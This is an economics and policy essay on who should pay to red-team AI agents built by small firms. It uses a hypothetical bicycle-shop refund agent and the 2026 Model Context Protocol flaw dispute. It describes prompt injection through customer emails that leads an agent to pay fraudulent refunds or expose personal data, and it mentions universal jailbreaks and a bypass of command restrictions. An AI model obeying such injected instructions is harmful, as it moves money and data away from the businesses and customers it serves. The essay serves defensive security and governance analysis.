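# Who Pays for Red-Teaming the Long Tail of AI Deployments

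## Small deployers, red-teaming and the missing incentive to test

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own products. Providers are the companies that develop these models. They sell access to a model over the internet or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Deployers are firms that build a foundation model into a product or service, with or without modifying the model. Some deployers are banks and airlines, but many more belong to the long tail of small firms with little revenue and few or no security staff.

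Criminals attack AI products as they attack any software that handles money or personal data. A firm can hire people to attack its product first, a practice called red-teaming, so that it can find and fix flaws in time. The big providers routinely red-team their models, but most firms in the long tail cannot afford to do the same for their products. Who should pay depends a good deal on what needs testing, which is easier to see by examining the parts of one product.

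### One agent in five layers

A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells and repairs bicycles online. It wants an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, to handle its customer email. The agent should look up orders, answer questions about delivery, and pay refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval.

The model is at the bottom, and the provider controls it. The provider trained it, decided which requests it should refuse, and can replace it with a newer version. The bicycle firm can do little more than pick a different model or, with some providers, fine-tune one, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Fine-tuning carries its own risk. In their April 2024 policy brief, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter point out that a model can gain or lose capabilities with each modification, sometimes without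 the developers intending it or noticing.

The next layer is the connecting software, which passes each email to the model and carries the model's output to the order database and the payment account. A help-desk vendor may own part of it, volunteers may maintain an open-source library inside that part, and a freelancer may have written the last forty lines. The bicycle firm probably could not name everyone who controls some of this layer.

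The firm writes the agent's instructions, a page or two of ordinary English on what tone to take, when a customer is due a refund and when to fetch a human. It also supplies most of the data, such as order histories, repair manuals and the returns policy. But the agent reads incoming email too, and anyone can send one. The firm decides what the agent reads but can't control what those emails contain, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads and meant to make it act against its user or operator.

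The damage depends on the agent's permissions, which the firm sets from the options its email and payment companies offer. These permissions determine, for example, whether the agent can see one customer's orders or everyone's, and whether a refund needs a person's approval. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, quotes a small firm whose only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. "It's like talking to our website," the firm said. An attacker who subverted that chatbot could embarrass the company, but could collect refunds by subverting the bicycle firm's agent.

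A shared flaw is a weakness in the model or in a common component, and it exposes every deployment built on it. A deployment-specific flaw is a weakness that one deployer creates through its own data, permissions, instructions or tools. The line between them can blur. For example, a model's tendency to follow instructions that arrive by email is a shared flaw, but it costs money only where a deployer has given the model a way to spend it.

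### What counts as red-teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American strategists kept the colours for their Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending "red teams" against classified computer systems.

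President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes that definition and draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how unsettled the term remains. In most exercises, people type prompts into a finished model and adjust them based on its responses. Practitioners who learned red-teaming in other fields often object that this ignores lessons from those fields, where a red team also examines the organisation around the system. To decide who pays, it is enough to define red-teaming as testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, in order to find flaws and fix them. Both the definition and the budget should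 include the fixing because, as Majumdar and colleagues remark, the exercise is merely a performance without it.

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with benchmark testing, which puts a fixed list of questions to a model and scores the answers. A benchmark is cheap to repeat and good for comparing models, and the bicycle firm could use one to check that its agent quotes the returns policy correctly. But a language model accepts any combination of letters, numbers and symbols as input, as Rehse and colleagues note, so a short list leaves nearly all possible inputs untried. A red-teamer reads each reply and adapts the next attempt to it, much as a criminal would.

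Conventional penetration testing means trying to break into a firm's computers and networks, for instance through a weak password or a server missing the latest updates. Small firms are more likely to have encountered this kind of test than any other, because many use outside IT contractors who sometimes arrange it, as DSIT's interviewees described. The bicycle firm could pass one and still have an agent that pays refunds to fraudsters, because the fraudster doesn't need to break in. The fraudster writes to a public address, and the agent issues the refund using its own valid login.

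Monitoring a system after release catches problems that earlier tests missed. Majumdar and colleagues regard it as indispensable because no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. But by the time a monitor raises an alarm, a real attacker is already targeting a system that customers are using.

Even thorough red-teaming cannot establish that a product is safe. Rehse and colleagues argue that nobody can completely rule out unwanted behaviour in a system with so many possible inputs. Testers can, however, measure how much money or skill it takes to produce that behaviour in a particular use. A claim that a product was tested therefore means little unless one knows how hard the testers tried.

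Providers normally test the model before release. Rehse and colleagues reported that most major developers of frontier models state that they red-team internally, and the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". (Under the Act, a firm that builds an AI system and markets it under its own name is also a "provider", and a "deployer" is anyone who uses such a system professionally.) Providers also test their own general-purpose products. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current red-teaming rarely goes beyond models and systems like ChatGPT and Claude, and so overlooks how a model behaves inside a larger application. A vendor of connecting software may test its own code.

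By default, nobody tests the bicycle firm's instructions, data and permissions, or the way all five layers work together. The provider has never seen them. The firm has, but the person who looks after its security is unlikely to be a specialist. DSIT asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for cyber security in each business it surveyed. In firms with fewer than ten staff, 3% of those people held an IT role, while 22% were the chief executive. In firms the size of the bicycle shop, the person was most often the office manager.

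### Two tests that nobody buys

Lack of expertise is only part of the problem. Even a firm that fully understood the risk might decline to test, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $2,000 a year. Finding and fixing the flaw costs $50,000. Together they can expect to lose $2 million a year, forty times the cost of finding and fixing the flaw. Yet no single deployer will pay $50,000 to save $2,000 a year, because recovering the money would take 25 years.

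The thousand firms could pool their money and pay $50 each. Even a group of 26 could cover the whole sum and come out slightly ahead within a year. But a repair to the model protects every firm that uses it, including those that didn't contribute, so each firm does best by keeping its $50 and hoping the others pay. This is free-riding, which means spending less on something because others' spending already provides the benefit. If enough firms reason this way, the collection fails. The practical obstacles are even worse, because the firms are bicycle shops and dental practices that have never heard of one another, and only the provider can repair the model.

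In this example, the losses fall only on the firms that decline to pay. Each would be better off by its own estimate if all of them had to pay, perhaps through a few dollars included in the price of the model.

A test of the bicycle firm's agent alone, with its particular refund rules and access to customer records, costs $5,000. It would save the firm an expected $3,000 and its customers $4,000 in stolen money and misused personal details. The benefits total $7,000, so the test is worth doing, but the firm doesn't buy it because it would lose $2,000.

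The shop has too little incentive to buy the test because $4,000 of the benefit goes to people who have no say in the decision. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. The problem is not free-riding, since no other deployer gains from a test of this shop's refund rules, and so the shop has nobody to pool with. The shop will buy the test if it has to bear more than $2,000 of its customers' losses, if someone offers a subsidy of more than $2,000, or if the price falls below $3,000. Rehse and colleagues treat it as a basic tenet of economics that whoever causes external costs should bear them, although they are writing about developers of frontier models, not shops.

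Some evidence suggests that the firm's own losses really are small. Among UK businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, DSIT found that the median cost of the most disruptive one, as the firms perceived it, was £0. For firms with fewer than fifty staff, the 95th percentile was only £4,000. Most of these incidents were phishing attempts, the figures leave out harm to customers, and DSIT cautions that rare, expensive crimes are hard to measure in a survey of its size. Still, an owner who sees numbers like these could reasonably decline to buy a security test.

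Customers should be willing to pay a little more to a shop that has had the test, but they cannot tell which shops those are. The test saves them $4,000, and an extra $2,500 spread over all of them would be enough to close the gap. But a tested agent and an untested one look the same from outside, and any firm can write on its website that it takes security seriously. The shop that tests therefore cannot recover the cost in its prices, and a rival that skipped the test undercuts it. This problem of hidden quality would persist even if every seller told the truth, because "tested" covers anything from an afternoon to a month of work. Rehse and colleagues observe that even the large developers follow no standard method and choose which results to publish.

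Business customers are better placed to ask questions, but most don't. DSIT found that only 15% of UK businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 11% required suppliers to hold any certificate or accreditation. Customers sometimes buy a product even when they know it has a defect. One medium-sized firm told the interviewers that it had bought a new customer-records system after pointing out that the system did not support multi-factor authentication. But sellers do respond when buyers insist. A small IT firm was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security, "purely because clients are asking for it". The certificate covers five areas, including firewalls, malware protection and software updates, but not the behaviour of AI agents, so even a customer who asks for it learns nothing about how the bicycle shop's agent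 behaves.

### How many small firms deploy AI, and how few review it

The most reliable figures on use come from the ONS, the UK's statistics office. In June 2026, 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology. Among businesses with ten or more, the share was 35%, up from about 12% in late 2023. Most of these firms are users rather than deployers, since drafting invoices with a chatbot, for example, doesn't expose customers to an agent. But about 31% of the smallest AI-using firms said they used AI to provide or personalise products or services. That is roughly 9% of all firms of that size, which is a fair estimate of how many use AI in what they sell but probably overstates how many have built an agent or a chatbot.

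Other surveys give much higher rates of use. *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the British Chambers of Commerce put the rate at 54% of UK firms, based on a sample almost entirely of small and medium-sized businesses. In the United States, *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) reports a rate of 61% from a survey of more than 400 small-business leaders by Pax8, a marketplace for AI and cloud software. ONS attributes such gaps partly to question wording, because executives give higher numbers when asked whether their firm uses any AI anywhere.

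Pax8 has since surveyed 1,150 managers at firms with 5 to 499 staff in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden about building AI as well as using it. IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster Than They Can* (2026) reports that 67% of the firms already engaged with AI had built at least one AI tool or workflow now in regular use. Among the builders, 46% were building or testing agents that complete multi-step tasks on their own. The share that formally reviewed what they had built and documented the review ranged from 23% in the United Kingdom to 45% in Sweden. In the United States it was 36%, and another 41% reviewed consistently but without documentation. In the previous six months, 35% of the AI-engaged firms had discovered AI running without approval, which nobody can have tested, since nobody in charge knew it existed. Pax8 sells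 to these firms through partners who would secure their AI, so it has an interest in the security gap looking wide. Its percentages also leave out firms that have not taken up AI.

The official British figures support the same conclusion, however. DSIT found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025 had practices in place to manage its security risks, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. A study by the research firm IDC for the software company Sage, reported by SecurityBrief UK, found 44% with no security measures specific to AI applications, and 45% of small and medium-sized firms naming a lack of AI security expertise as their biggest barrier. None of these figures measures red-teaming directly. A written policy or an internal review is a far smaller undertaking than paying someone to attack the product, so presumably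 well under a quarter of small deployers have done the latter.

Until recently a small firm could expect attackers to ignore it because it offered them too little money. An attacker weighs the expected haul against the cost of the attempt. If an attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time and a bicycle shop yields $300 on average (invented figures again), the attacker goes elsewhere. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to $20, the shop is worth attacking, and so are the other 999 firms with the same flaw. DSIT's interviewees already thought in late 2025 that phishing had become easier for attackers, although the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack was 43%, the same as a year before. The pressure became more obvious in 2026. *‘Nobody’s Ready’*, an article in The Information about the security spending that followed a wave of AI-found bugs, opens with a software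 startup called Atomicwork. After a series of incidents within 48 hours, its chief executive told roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security, which the bicycle shop could not do because it has no engineers.

There are four main approaches to paying for red-teaming. The provider could pay, because only it can repair the model and it could spread the cost over all the model's users. The deployer could pay, because it chose the data and permissions, and it profits from the product. A common fund, financed by providers, deployers or governments, could pay for work that benefits many firms at once. The fourth approach is to rely on liability instead of choosing a payer in advance. Courts and legislators decide who is liable when an agent causes harm, insurers price that liability, and whoever bears it works out whether testing costs less than paying claims.

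## The case that model providers should pay

If a model tends to obey instructions hidden in email, the bicycle shop and every other firm that uses the model can each work around the problem, but only the provider can retrain the model. When the model runs on the provider's computers, one improved version can protect all of those firms, including the ones that didn't know they were exposed.

When a flaw isn't fixed at its source, each firm has to fix it itself. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that fixed the same weakness in their own servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and an Indonesian city. All five can afford engineers, but a small firm with the same weakness might never learn of it.

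The provider also knows more than its customers about how its model fails. It employs people to attack its models, can examine the model's internal workings, and can see how customers use it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that companies offering closed models (those whose weights stay private) can monitor usage and may be able to respond faster to misuse. If a fraudster emails the same trick to 500 shops, each shop sees only one strange email, but a provider that serves all 500 may notice the pattern.

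Finally, the provider can recover the cost through its prices. It could add the $50 from the earlier invented example to each deployer's annual bill, instead of leaving the firms to organise a collection. No firm could then free-ride, because a firm that doesn't pay can't use the model.

Supporters of this position conclude that the provider is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of efforts to avoid them. Pursuing that goal often means placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing most people would call wrong.

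Calabresi treated spreading losses as a separate goal from preventing them. A $1 million loss does less damage when a million people pay a dollar each than when it ruins one family. The argument about prices concerns spreading, while the arguments about repairs and expertise concern prevention, and a party may be able to do one but not the other. A large bank could spread the cost of stolen bicycles over its customers, for example, but it can't lock the bicycles up. The cheapest avoider also depends on the harm. The provider may be able to make a model harder to fool more cheaply than anyone else, even if the shop is the one that can most cheaply prevent unlimited refunds.

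### Secure by design

The US government applied similar reasoning to software in 2023. In March, the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* proposed shifting responsibility for cybersecurity from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It urged software makers to build products that are "secure by design" and to ship them with the safest settings on by default, at no extra charge.

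Software makers often publish "hardening guides", which list the settings that a customer should tighten. The agencies suggested shipping products with those settings already tightened, along with "loosening guides" that explain the risks of relaxing each one. A bicycle shop that never opens the manual would then have the safe settings.

The policy relied mainly on persuasion. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge to make measurable progress within a year on goals such as wider use of multi-factor authentication. The government had more leverage as a customer, and it required companies selling software to federal agencies to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices.

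Much of this has since weakened. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two advisers who had led CISA's campaign, left the agency in the spring of 2025. That June, President Trump cancelled a Biden plan to make suppliers back their signed statements with evidence. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for the statements and let each agency decide what assurance it wanted. The principles remain in the United States as voluntary guidance, while the European Union has written similar ones into law in its Cyber Resilience Act.

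### The Model Context Protocol dispute

In April 2026, a disagreement over the Model Context Protocol showed how the argument works in practice. The protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The bicycle shop could use it to link its order database to any of several models without writing new software for each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it.

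By the time of the dispute, Anthropic had given the protocol away. In *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, Soria Parra (2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that the protocol was going to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as founding contributors. Anthropic still maintained the official software kits that developers use to build on the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

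A month after the donation, researchers at OX Security, a company that sells software-security tools, told Anthropic about a design flaw in those kits. An attacker could use the flaw to run commands on other people's machines and take control of them. The researchers published their findings on 15 April 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* puts the number of vulnerable installations at up to 200,000. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the researchers extrapolated this figure from about 7,000 servers they found on the public internet. They also ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, which is better evidence of danger than the estimate.

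OX asked for a fix at the source. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical post by a blogger who has built a competing tool, lists four proposals. The kits could run only programs that a developer had declared in advance, block the riskiest commands, or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode". Fourth, marketplaces could verify the add-ons they distribute. Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". OX also reported the problem to individual projects in more than 30 disclosures. It marked three of the ten products in its published list as patched.

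The phrase "the developer's responsibility", which many accounts say Anthropic used about security, comes from OX's description of Anthropic's position. VentureBeat found that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record. The flyingpenguin post quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic called the design "a secure default" but assigned no duties to anyone. LangChain, which makes popular software for building agents, came closer to the disputed phrase when it told OX that an application's author is responsible for checking input from untrusted sources.

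OX complains that tens of thousands of developers must now each implement the same protection correctly. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, points out that many of them are not security engineers. Even those who try may not succeed. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had restricted which commands users could run, but OX bypassed the restrictions in a single step. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that Anthropic's position was internally consistent but that it was unrealistic to rely on thousands of developers to interpret the same boundary correctly.

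Anthropic's defenders reply that the disputed function exists to start programs on the user's own machine. They argue that anyone who can change its settings already has permission to run commands there, so the software is working as intended. VentureBeat adds that restricting the protocol might break that function or just move the danger to whatever program it starts.

Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, thinks the protocol is no riskier than ordinary software installation. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) lists well-known developer tools that also run commands found in a settings file. One of them, the data-science program Jupyter, has done so since about 2015 without anyone calling it a critical flaw. Hirschberg compares the approvals that six such tools require before running anything, and the protocol ranks in the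 middle. Two of the six require no approval. He suspects OX chose its target because Anthropic's name attracts headlines.

Hirschberg accepts that OX's research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs. He also concedes that AI agents have made the whole category more dangerous. Older tools rely on a person having looked at a settings file before the computer acts on it, but an attacker can now trick an agent into changing the file. He considers this an industry-wide problem and suggests that tools ask for fresh approval whenever such a file changes.

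His comparison weakens the charge that Anthropic was unusually careless. But it has little bearing on who could reduce the danger most cheaply, because a common risk can still be cheapest to fix at the source. Among OX's proposals, blocking risky commands looks doubtful, given how easily OX defeated the restrictions at Flowise. Turning the function off by default looks more promising. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that developers could re-enable it with an option whose name made the danger plain, which is close to what CISA meant by a loosening guide. Some existing products would have stopped working until their developers changed them, but this would probably have cost less than leaving every developer to discover and solve the problem alone. The new default would not have protected a user who installed a malicious add-on believing it was genuine.

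OX exaggerates in saying that a change at the source would have protected everyone "instantly". A provider can replace a model on its own computers without its customers doing anything, but a developer who uses a software development kit has to install the new version, and the freelancer who wrote the bicycle shop's last forty lines of code may no longer be available to do that.

Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend caution with the function. The protocol's next revision came on 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement describes stricter login checks and many other changes, but none to the behaviour that OX had criticised. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), citing the internet company Akamai, reported that the revision would remove several old risks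 for everyone but give developers new ones to manage. Kale's *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) makes the same complaint, drawing on experience of building agents for large companies. All four main software kits supported the revision on its first day, which suggests that the people who run a protocol can deliver improvements and hand work to their users equally quickly.

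### What providers already pay for

Providers test new models with their own staff and also bring in outsiders to attack the models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, so taxpayers pay part of the cost.

After release, providers offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Google opened a dedicated bounty for its AI products that October, with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 for an exceptionally good and original report. By then it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related bugs through its existing programme. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single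 method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The exclusions in providers' bounty programmes matter more to the long tail than the amounts they pay. OpenAI's security bounty does not pay for jailbreaks or for getting a model to write something offensive. Google's AI bounty has similar exclusions, although it pays when an attack makes a Google product take a harmful action in someone's account. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty that covers prompt injection against its own agents. But a researcher who discovered that the bicycle shop's agent pays refunds to strangers could not claim a reward from any of these programmes unless the cause was in the provider's own systems.

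A provider can also limit what it pays for by deciding what counts as a flaw. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy refers researchers to a list of intentional behaviours that don't qualify as vulnerabilities. The policy also makes deployers responsible for isolating certain programs from the rest of their systems. Every project needs such a list, or its volunteers would be overwhelmed by reports about features that work as intended. But when maintainers list a dangerous behaviour, someone else has to pay to deal with it.

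Providers sometimes pay to secure software that other people own. A week before OX published its report, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme that uses its Mythos model to find flaws in other organisations' software. OX called on Anthropic to show the same commitment to its own protocol. Glasswing shows that a leading provider can afford far more testing than its bounties pay for. But the programme's best-known participants, such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, already had large security teams.

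### Permissions, prices and open weights

The provider cannot see what each deployer has allowed its agent to do. The bicycle shop's instructions pass through the provider's computers with every request, but the refund limit may exist only in the shop's account with its payment company. Even a provider that read every message would have trouble telling a generous refund from a fraudulent one. Each shop's owner already knows its returns policy, but the provider would have to learn thousands of them.

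The protocol dispute included mistakes of this sort. OX's researchers found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, open to anyone on the internet. Critics could reasonably object, as flyingpenguin acknowledges, that LangFlow was meant to run on a private machine and its owners had set it up badly. Anthropic had no way to know where they had installed it. Marketplaces were sometimes better placed than either side to prevent harm. When OX submitted a harmless test add-on to eleven of them, nine published it and only GitHub rejected it.

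A provider can still make good permissions easier to set. The July revision of the protocol, for example, made it easier for a tool to stop and ask the user a question before it acts. The database company Supabase said in the announcement that it would use this to confirm actions such as deleting data. The bicycle shop could use the same feature to require a person to approve each refund. The provider's work would leave the shop with almost nothing to build, but the shop would still have to decide to add the safeguard.

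The pricing objection is that careful deployers would subsidise careless ones. Suppose one shop's agent can only draft refunds for a person to approve, while another's can refund any amount to anyone. The provider adds $60 (all figures here are invented) to each shop's annual bill to cover testing and customers' losses. If the careful shop accounts for $10 of the cost and the careless shop for $110, the careful shop overpays by the $50 that the careless shop underpays. Adding an approval step wouldn't lower the careless shop's bill.

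This objection is strong when the provider covers losses or pays to test each deployer's product. It is much weaker when the provider tests only the model, because finding a shared flaw costs the same whatever refund limits customers have set. The careful shop also benefits from a model that is harder to trick. In principle the provider could charge more for riskier agents, as car insurers do for worse drivers, but it would need to know each agent's permissions, which it cannot see.

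A provider that tests more and charges more may also lose customers, because a shop that can't judge how thoroughly two providers have tested their models will be tempted to buy from the cheaper one. A rule that applied to every provider would reduce this competitive pressure, although formal models suggest that a provider may test too little even when it bears part of the cost.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The publisher may earn nothing from a firm that downloads the weights, so it may have no way to pass on the cost of testing. It also can't monitor or repair copies that run on other people's computers. It can publish a better version, but each deployer must find out about it, install it and repeat any fine-tuning. Partnership on AI adds that people who modify a model can remove the safeguards the publisher paid to build.

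The publisher of an open model can do most before release, while it still holds the only copy. Partnership on AI records a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard than closed ones at that stage, because fewer remedies are available later. Publishers can also give away protective tools, as Meta did with Llama Guard, a model that developers can use to filter harmful content. Pre-release work and free tools both cost money that the publisher may be unable to recover. If publishers also had to pay for every later failure, they might stop releasing weights, and small firms would lose some of the cheapest models available to them.

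Many small deployers, however, rent access to open models from a hosting company, which collects a fee, can monitor usage and can replace a faulty copy for all its customers at once. Much of the case for charging providers therefore applies to hosts too, although a host that didn't train the model may not know how to repair it. If the bicycle shop downloads the weights and runs them on its own computer, no provider or host collects a fee from it or can fix its copy.

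## The case that deployers should pay

Those who would charge deployers think the bicycle shop should pay for testing even when it rents its model from a large provider. The shop decides what its agent may read and do, and it keeps the profit. It also knows what a failure would cost, or could work that out far more easily than a provider. The owner knows that most orders come to about $90 but a few electric bikes sell for $3,000, and that refunds come out of the account that pays the wages. If the agent can't earn enough to cover the cost of securing it, it costs more than it is worth, and a subsidy from the provider would hide that.

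### One model in two products

Suppose a cookery website builds a recipe assistant on the same model as the bicycle shop's agent. The assistant reads only what visitors type and can only reply with text. The provider has tested the model and found that 2% of attempts to subvert it succeed (these figures are invented). If attackers make 500 attempts on each product and the rate holds, ten succeed against each. On the cookery website, ten attackers get the rude replies they were trying to get. The bicycle shop pays ten refunds of $200, a total of $2,000. If the shop raises its refund limit to $1,000 without any change to the model, the same ten attacks could cost it $10,000.

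The rate probably won't apply to the shop either, because the provider measured it using its own instructions and simulated tools. The shop's instructions might ask the agent to be generous with upset customers, which would help a fraudster who claims to be upset. An approval step would make fraud harder, since a person could refuse a payment even after an attacker had fooled the model.

Some failures don't require anyone to fool the model. If the shop's payment software will refund any order to any card, the agent can send money to the wrong person even when it follows its instructions. The provider's test could not have caught this, because it didn't include the payment software. A test of a refund agent also wouldn't cover the recipe assistant's problems, such as suggesting peanuts to a visitor who has mentioned an allergy.

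The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition under the standards body OASIS, lists separate red-team tests for the model, the platform that runs it and the finished application. It also works through a case close to the bicycle shop's, in which prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal details from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for the isolation between its customers that limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer should have checked incoming text and kept the chatbot away from the personal details, and the deploying organisation should have decided which data the chatbot could reach. The developer and the deploying organisation may be separate departments or firms when a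 large company is involved, but in the bicycle shop they are the same few people, perhaps with help from a freelancer.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Insurers worry about it because a driver with full cover has less reason to lock the car.

Suppose an employee of the bicycle shop spends 30 hours a year approving refunds, which costs the shop $750 and prevents $2,500 in fraud (these figures are also invented). If the shop bears its own losses, it will keep the approvals, because they leave it $1,750 better off. If the provider reimburses fraud, the shop saves $750 by dropping the approvals, and the provider loses $2,500. Even an honest owner might let the checks lapse, because they are dull and the shop loses nothing without them. The provider could refuse to reimburse shops that skip approvals, but it usually can't tell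 which ones do.

This argument is much stronger against reimbursing losses than against paying for tests. A shop that gets a free test still loses its own money if it ignores the results. But no matter who pays for the test, the shop bears its customers' losses only if someone makes it.

### What deployers have already agreed to

Most deployers accept nearly all the risk when they sign up. The standard contracts of three large suppliers are similar: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, and the customer agreement that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated in June 2026. Each includes an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's legal costs and damages if a third party sues.

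| Supplier | Customer's duty to check | Warranty of quality | Cap on either side's liability | Supplier's indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluate whether outputs suit the intended use, and where a person should review them | None | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims |
| OpenAI | Evaluate whether outputs are accurate and appropriate | Services match their documentation | Payments over the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims |
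| AWS | Configure the services properly and secure its own accounts and content | None | Payments for the service concerned over the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims |

The indemnities cover matters such as copyright, so none of them would reimburse a shop whose agent paid a fraudster. Even for copyright, Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining its service with someone else's technology, and AWS's covers AI output only from a list of Amazon's own services.

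The caps are low for small customers. If the bicycle shop paid $40 a month for its model (an invented price), it could normally recover no more than $480, even if it proved that the provider's mistake cost it $5,000. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and some countries' laws limit what a contract can exclude.

Customers also indemnify providers, and the liability caps don't apply to those indemnities. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build, and AWS's customers must indemnify it against claims about their use of its services. Anthropic requires less, mainly indemnity for claims about the data a customer supplies or about prohibited uses. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent leaks a shopper's address and the shopper sues both the shop and OpenAI. Under OpenAI's terms, the shop could owe OpenAI far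 more than OpenAI could owe the shop.

None of the three agreements requires red-teaming by name. AWS comes closest in its other documents. *Prompt injection security*, a guidance page for customers of its model-rental service, Bedrock, advises them to test their applications regularly and states that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". The terms for a payment service that AWS was still previewing in May 2026 require customers to test and monitor their agents as appropriate, and make customers "solely responsible" for any transactions. A shop can't avoid these duties by switching between these suppliers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's clause on evaluating outputs for customers who rent Anthropic's models through AWS.

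AWS justifies its position by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Database companies don't take the blame for SQL injection, because application developers can prevent it almost completely by using standard features that keep commands separate from data. But a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, so a customer can make prompt injection harder but can't rule it out. CoSAI's division, in which the provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and the developer for what surrounds it, fits the technology better. AWS's wording assigns no responsibility to the company that trained the model, although AWS trains some of the models it rents out.

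The same disagreement appears over agents that work with little supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for supervising its agents, called dots, and for what the agents do. CoSAI would have the supplier of an agent platform share accountability once an agent acts alone within its area, as the bicycle shop's agent does for refunds under $200. The deploying organisation would remain accountable for setting the agent's limits.

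Microsoft separates an AI product into a platform, an application and its use, and generally assigns the security of each to whoever does the work. Microsoft secures the infrastructure and provides platform-level safeguards, while customers remain accountable for how they apply AI. Responsibility therefore follows control fairly closely, as supporters of charging deployers want.

The liability terms follow control much less closely. If a flaw in the model causes a loss, the deployer still bears nearly all of it, even though only the provider could have fixed the model. Moral hazard then applies to the provider, which saves money by testing less while its customers bear the losses. The provider still has a reputation to protect, and large customers may negotiate better terms, but a twelve-person bicycle shop has to accept the standard ones. The contracts show who pays now, but they are weak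 evidence of who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

### Regulating firms that modify models

Governments could also require deployers to test. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examines how the European Union and the United Kingdom might regulate firms that fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model. It excludes firms that use a model unchanged but includes those that change the software around it, known as scaffolding. The bicycle shop might therefore qualify, depending on what the freelancer built. The paper is also concerned with much graver harms than stolen refunds, including help with chemical weapons.

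They compare three policies. Governments could regulate the modifying firms directly, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

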